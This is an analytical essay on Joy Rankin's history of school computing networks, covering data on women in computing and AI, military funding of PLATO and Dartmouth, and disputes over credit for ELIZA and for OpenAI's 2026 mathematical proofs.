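In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021), Thomas Misa, a historian and former director of the Charles Babbage Institute, tested a popular account in which women made up 30 to 50 percent of programmers in the 1950s or 1960s until men pushed them out. He used first names to identify women among more than 50,000 people, mainly from 1950 to 1980, when government data are sparse. The names came from membership and conference lists of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and from six groups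 of computer users.

Misa found no systematic data to support it. In 1948 the ACM had 27 identifiable women and 330 identifiable men, so women made up 7.6 percent. Their share of the computing community stayed at around 10 percent or less until about 1960. It then rose to between roughly 12 and 20 percent in the user groups by the end of the 1970s, and kept rising. In government statistics, women's share of the computing workforce peaked at 38 percent in the mid-1980s and had dropped to 27 percent by 2011. Misa concludes that today's gender bias came from cultural changes in the 1980s, and that the profession's earlier growth had drawn women in.

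This contradicts Rankin's claim in the Slate essay that many women in computing "were gradually pushed out" as the field professionalized in the 1960s and 1970s. Some women may have been pushed out, but women's overall share was growing. That growth also makes Dartmouth a less likely cause of the later imbalance, since BASIC spread through schools in the same years. Rankin could reply that the effect was delayed, because boys who learned BASIC at school in the 1970s reached college and the job market around the time women's share peaked. The dates fit, but she would need evidence about who those students were and what they did next.

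Women's share fell in just one user group, the one for customers of Digital Equipment, which published UGLY. The share fell only from 9.5 percent in 1968 to 8.2 percent in 1976, and Misa has three years of data with about 700 people in each, so the drop could easily be chance.

His data probably undercount women in junior jobs, because employers decided whom to send to user-group meetings. The 1970 census put women at 22.5 percent of the computing workforce, higher than their share of most of his groups in that period. A share of 10 or 20 percent also does not prove equal treatment. His lists cannot explain why women's share later fell. He suggests several possible causes, including the rise of personal computers, gendered characters in video games, and films and magazines that celebrated male nerds, but says these need more research. If he is right about personal computers, that would support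 Rankin's larger argument, because the move away from shared networks would have helped reduce women's share of the field as well as cutting them off from other users.

Misa's figures don't affect Rankin's account of MIT, because an attendance list doesn't record how people behaved at the meeting. According to the MIT report, the number of women among computer science graduate students rose from 7 (6 percent) in 1973 to 19 (12.1 percent) in 1982. This growth happened during the years when the women were having the experiences they wrote about, which fits Manne's view that women's success often provokes a backlash. But if hostility can accompany both a rise and a fall in women's share, head counts can neither confirm nor refute Rankin's theory.

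In later work on computing research, *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science* (2024), Misa found that women's authorship grew between 1970 and 2000 in all 13 of the ACM's founding special interest groups. By contrast, his *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), which covers authors at the field's leading conference from 1976 to 2010, identifies a dozen years of statistically significant gender exclusion. Misa also finds bias in computing, though he disputes the usual account of when it became established.

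### Women in AI since 2019

Before Rankin led its research on gender, race and power, the AI Now Institute published an early survey of the AI workforce by Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford. *Discriminating Systems* (2019) reported that women were 18 percent of authors at leading AI conferences, 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. More than 80 percent of AI professors were men. The report had no comparable figures for Black AI researchers, but Black employees made up 2.5 percent of Google's whole workforce and 4 percent at both Facebook and Microsoft.

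Recent figures look higher, but they count different groups of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts women at 27.65 percent of American AI authors and inventors in 2025, using a dataset much broader than the leading conferences. The gender balance has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country it covers. In contrast, the World Economic Forum (2025) found that women's share of LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills rose from 23.5 percent in 2018 to 29.4 percent in early 2025. Both findings can be true, because many more people use AI skills at work than publish research or file patents.

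The supply of graduates explains only some of the gap. In 2024 women earned 27 percent of American bachelor's degrees in subjects related to AI software, 36 percent of master's degrees and 31 percent of doctorates, according to Stanford HAI, compared with nearly 60 percent of degrees in all subjects. Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented at every level. According to a LinkedIn analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, reported by Carrier Management (2026), women held 27 percent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 percent elsewhere. Their share was smaller among executives with AI backgrounds, at 13 percent in the AI industry and about 19 percent in other sectors.

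Women made up 26 percent of new American hires for AI roles in 2025 and half of hires for other jobs, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Men took 82 percent of new "member of technical staff" jobs, the usual title for people who build models at AI laboratories, where the median advertised salary in 2026 is $223,000. Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, are split about evenly between men and women and have a median pay of $51,000.

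## Disputes over influence, funding and credit in computing and AI

Hardly anyone denies that students were writing programs and playing games over telephone lines years before Apple existed. But someone can accept this and still think the founders matter more, because coming first doesn't guarantee influence. Norse sailors, for example, reached North America five centuries before Columbus, with very little effect on later history.

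### Did the school networks shape later computing?

In its description of Rankin's book, the publisher claims that the people on these networks helped shape the digital world "just as much as" the garage hobbyists and billionaires of Palo Alto. According to other publicity for the book, though, the personal computer "undoubtedly liberated users from corporate mainframes" and brought computing into homes.

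BASIC is the strongest evidence for Rankin's critique. Bill Gates learned to program in 1968 at Lakeside School in Seattle, on a teletype connected to a General Electric time-sharing computer. The school's mothers' club paid for the teletype with money from a rummage sale. In 1975 Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair, which became Microsoft's first product. Steve Wozniak wrote another version for Apple. In 1977 the Apple II, the Commodore PET and Radio Shack's TRS-80 all went on sale with BASIC built in, so buyers who had used it on a school terminal could start programming right away.

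Users also had plenty of programs to type in. In her essay for Cohen and Richmond, Rankin notes that Time magazine called *101 BASIC Computer Games* "the single most influential book of the BASIC era". In his review of *A People's History of Computing in the United States*, Joshua Specht adds that time-sharing systems pioneered the ease of use that a mass technology needed.

Intel developed its first microprocessor for Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, and schools had no part in it. BASIC had rivals. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, had a simple interactive language called JOSS running in 1963, and Digital Equipment sold a similar one, FOCAL, that needed very little memory. If BASIC had never existed, Gates and Allen could probably have sold something like FOCAL, but far fewer customers would already have known the language. Cheap processors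 made personal computers possible, and the networks help explain what people did with them and why so many could do it at once.

Apple's sales to schools are weaker evidence than they look. Apple sold about 35,000 computers in 1979, and the roughly 500 that Minnesota schools bought in the first year of their contract equaled only 1 to 2 percent of that. The contract probably mattered more for software, because MECC wrote and adapted programs for the Apple II, which gave schools in other states a reason to buy the same machine. Radio Shack might have had that advantage if it had followed Minnesota's bidding rules.

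PLATO had a clear influence on later online communities through Ray Ozzie, who used it as a student and later modelled Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents inside companies, on its message boards. Today's email developed on ARPANET, a network that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened in 1969 to connect research computers. PLATO's users were sending messages too, but today's email did not come from them. Specht quotes Rankin's own observation that people valued ARPANET only after they found an unplanned use for it, electronic mail.

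The publisher also says the networks laid the groundwork for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. This seems overstated, because lawyers had a much older model in the common-carrier rules for telegraph and telephone companies.

Gates is a very good example, but he is only one person. A historian could test the larger claim by finding out where the first few thousand buyers of the Altair and Apple II, and the early staff of Microsoft and Apple, learned to program. If most of them learned at school and college terminals, "just as much" would be defensible, at least for software. If most were engineers and radio amateurs who learned at work, the networks would be mainly a precedent.

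### Military money

Rankin offers the classroom networks as an alternative to a history full of businesses and the military. But the Army, Navy and Air Force funded the University of Illinois laboratory where PLATO began. According to The Nation, PLATO's promoters presented it early on as an instructional machine to attract substantial military money. The same review also describes the broader windfall of federal money that the Cold War brought to universities.

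Dartmouth's military ties were less direct. General Electric, which supplied its computers, was one of the country's largest defense contractors and turned Dartmouth's time-sharing system into a commercial service. The Kiewit Computation Center was named after Peter Kiewit, an Omaha builder who had briefly studied at Dartmouth and helped pay for the center. His company had helped build the Thule air base in Greenland and a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. But work for banks contributed a good deal to General Electric's computer business. One of its early successes was ERMA, a check-processing system. Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the chatbot ELIZA, worked on ERMA, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

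Minnesota, where school districts pooled their own money, fits Rankin's account best. But even there, the local computer makers whose employees sat on school boards sold many machines to the government.

Rankin's best reply on military funding is that paying for a network is different from deciding what it is for. The military did not ask for a program that composed haiku. When the White House threatened PLATO's funding over its political forum, the Pentagon relayed the threat, which suggests that the military had not wanted the forum. ARPANET also supports her argument, because the military was interested in command and control, while researchers used the network to write to one another.

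This reply is persuasive about purpose, but it makes her argument about credit harder to defend. Rankin wants readers to notice that public institutions paid for personal computing before Apple sold it. The Pentagon is also a public institution, so if National Science Foundation money earns the public some credit, Air Force money should earn it the same credit. To be consistent, Rankin would have to credit every funder for paying and treat the question of who chose the uses separately.

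Proposals and progress reports in the Illinois grant files would probably show whether funding officers asked for particular features or only provided the money. If they specified much of the design, PLATO was a military training project that students also enjoyed. If they mostly left Don Bitzer's group alone, Rankin's account needs only a longer discussion of funding.

### Objections to Rankin's method

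Cohen and Richmond, who edited Rankin's essay on MIT, consider histories of forgotten people important and cite Rankin's book as one. But they worry that stories of forgotten pioneers and stories of famous ones reinforce each other. A forgotten pioneer is interesting partly because of the famous one, so every new counterexample keeps the famous man at the center. Companies can also celebrate forgotten pioneers to look inclusive without giving up any power.

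Rankin's editors would rather have stranger histories that don't start from today's industry, such as Jacob Gaboury's essay, which they published alongside hers. Gaboury writes about Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who got access to the University of Manchester's computer in 1951 and programmed it to write love letters. Strachey's story is not a rival to the garage founder story, and neither he nor Alan Turing seems to have thought the program important.

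Cohen and Richmond's worry fits the beginning and end of Rankin's book better than the middle. She names the Silicon Valley mythology at the start, and The Nation quotes her closing call to "overwrite" it. But the story of Minnesota teachers paying long-distance charges to reach a computer in New Hampshire is worth reading whether or not it counters the founder story. Cohen and Richmond's introduction also gives no example of a company using a counterexample in the way they fear. Their alternative has a practical problem too, because readers who already know the founder story will treat Dartmouth as its prologue unless somebody tells them not to.

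Audrey Watters read Rankin's book while writing a history of teaching machines. On Teaching Machines, she says that Rankin mentions such machines only a handful of times and does not connect PLATO to the behaviourist psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who built them in the 1950s. Their machines asked a student one small question at a time and immediately confirmed the right answer. Skinner had trained pigeons on similar principles, using food as the reward. Watters thinks most of the educational software that succeeded descends from the psychologists' laboratories, where "students are pigeons, not co-creators".

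This criticism is serious because it offers another explanation for how computing citizens became consumers. Rankin emphasizes the switch from shared networks to machines that people bought, but a student could be passive on a publicly funded network too. Individualized teaching was one of PLATO's goals, and someone answering its questions had much less control than someone at the next terminal writing a game. Records of the hours people spent on lessons and on their own programs and messages, if they survive, would show which kind of use was typical. The Nation, summarizing Rankin, also describes harassment among PLATO users, with men sending women obscene messages and threatening them in computer labs.

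Specht is more sympathetic. He thinks Rankin has enough evidence to discredit the Silicon Valley myth, though he calls the story it tells incomplete rather than unimportant. He also doubts that the myth will go away, and wishes she had said more about why it is so powerful and what people could do with her alternative. He attributes its power to ideology, since a story about enterprise supports the belief that business and the profit motive produce our greatest achievements.

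The founder story may owe as much to the survival and publicity of companies like Apple as to belief in private enterprise. Apple still exists, advertises constantly and puts its name on things people carry around, while Minnesota sold MECC in 1991. France offers a way to compare the two explanations. In the 1980s its state telephone service gave millions of households a free terminal, the Minitel, for looking up numbers, shopping and chatting. If French people who remember the Minitel still tell the history of online life as a story about Californians, belief in private enterprise probably matters less than the success of American companies and their publicity.

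### Who gets credit for AI?

Rankin's essay on MIT's AI laboratory does not discuss who deserves credit for AI, though her second book may yet do so. Applying her critique of the founder story to AI is therefore an inference, but an obvious one given her work.

The early history of AI supports about half of Rankin's critique. AI and time-sharing developed together. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, later suggested time-sharing to Thomas Kurtz, by Kurtz's account. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky founded MIT's AI laboratory in 1959, and Smithsonian magazine reports that Minsky called better time-sharing a critical step towards AI in a 1961 paper. ARPA paid for much of the work that followed. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says that military and intelligence contracts largely funded early AI research. The public therefore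 paid for AI, as it did for computing in Minnesota, but the money went to a small number of experts at elite universities, with no equivalent of the schoolchildren on Dartmouth's network.

The history of ELIZA is a better place to look for someone missing from the record. Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used simple rules to turn the sentence into a question, roughly as some psychotherapists do. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, not a chatbot, and that its fame owed a lot to lucky timing. In an often repeated story, his secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room.

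Weizenbaum never published the secretary's name. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched for it in the staff lists of Project MAC, the MIT project where he worked. They found that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in ELIZA's best-known sample conversation, who may have been another person or a composite of several. The wording of that conversation also differs between a March 1965 printout and the version Weizenbaum published in 1966, so someone had edited it. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they believed they knew the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

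It is unclear how historians should acknowledge Weizenbaum's secretary in the story of ELIZA. As far as anyone knows, she did not write the program. Reactions like hers alarmed Weizenbaum and helped turn him into a critic of AI, but researchers normally keep the people they observe anonymous, and the only wish of hers he recorded was for privacy. A historian working as Rankin does might learn more by asking what the dozens of people on Project MAC's support staff did all day, which would credit the secretary for her job rather than for one private moment.

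Today's honours go mostly to people at the top. In December 2025 Time magazine made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year and put eight of them on a cover. Seven ran technology companies or AI laboratories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The eighth was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs a start-up. Li's best-known work, the image collection ImageNet, depended on tens of thousands of online workers who labelled the pictures. The cover shows the eight on a steel beam, imitating a famous 1932 photograph of ironworkers, most of them still unidentified, eating lunch above Manhattan.

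Some of the hardest disputes about credit in AI are between experts. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 25 November, a committee of five specialists reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee also had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed, because OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills.

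That finding resembles Rankin's complaint about Silicon Valley, because in both cases a company announces a result and earlier contributors are overlooked. But the people OpenAI under-credited were presumably other specialists with publications that a committee could check, while the students and teachers Rankin writes about had mostly newsletters.

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how many people's work a result can build on. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its system had shown that a smoothly forced flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI models on related problems for about a year, building on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Smithsonian magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest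 honours in mathematics.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the method for the full problem was similar but denied that their work had influenced the company's. OpenAI later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognize their priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the offer as a sign that OpenAI did not think the allegation baseless. The offer could equally be an easy way to end an embarrassing argument. Anyone can run the computer check on the proof, but establishing where the idea came from would require OpenAI's internal messages and the agents' logs.

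The same episode also supports giving laboratory leaders distinct credit. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, about 10,000 AI agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished in 88 hours. The Next Web points out that only organizations able to spend on that scale could reproduce such results. Someone had to raise the money, hire the researchers and commit to the approach before anyone knew it would work.

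Public funders had not always been willing to take that risk. Bender says that American and British funding for AI fell sharply after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. Universities kept the field going, but no university could have paid for the systems that companies built in the 2020s. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing a modern chatbot with ELIZA is like comparing a 747 with the Wright brothers' plane. By that comparison, those who organized the building of modern chatbots did something that ELIZA's creator had not.

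Crediting people for specific contributions also makes it clearer who is to blame for specific decisions. If everyone who ever labelled a picture or wrote a web page is said to have made ChatGPT, the executives who decided to release it can more easily avoid blame for that decision. Leaders should get credit for the decisions they made and the organizations they built, but credit for the ideas and most of the work belongs to other people. Companies could record those contributions far more easily than Dartmouth could in 1964. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 already lists hundreds of contributors by role, but data annotators rarely appear by name in such lists.
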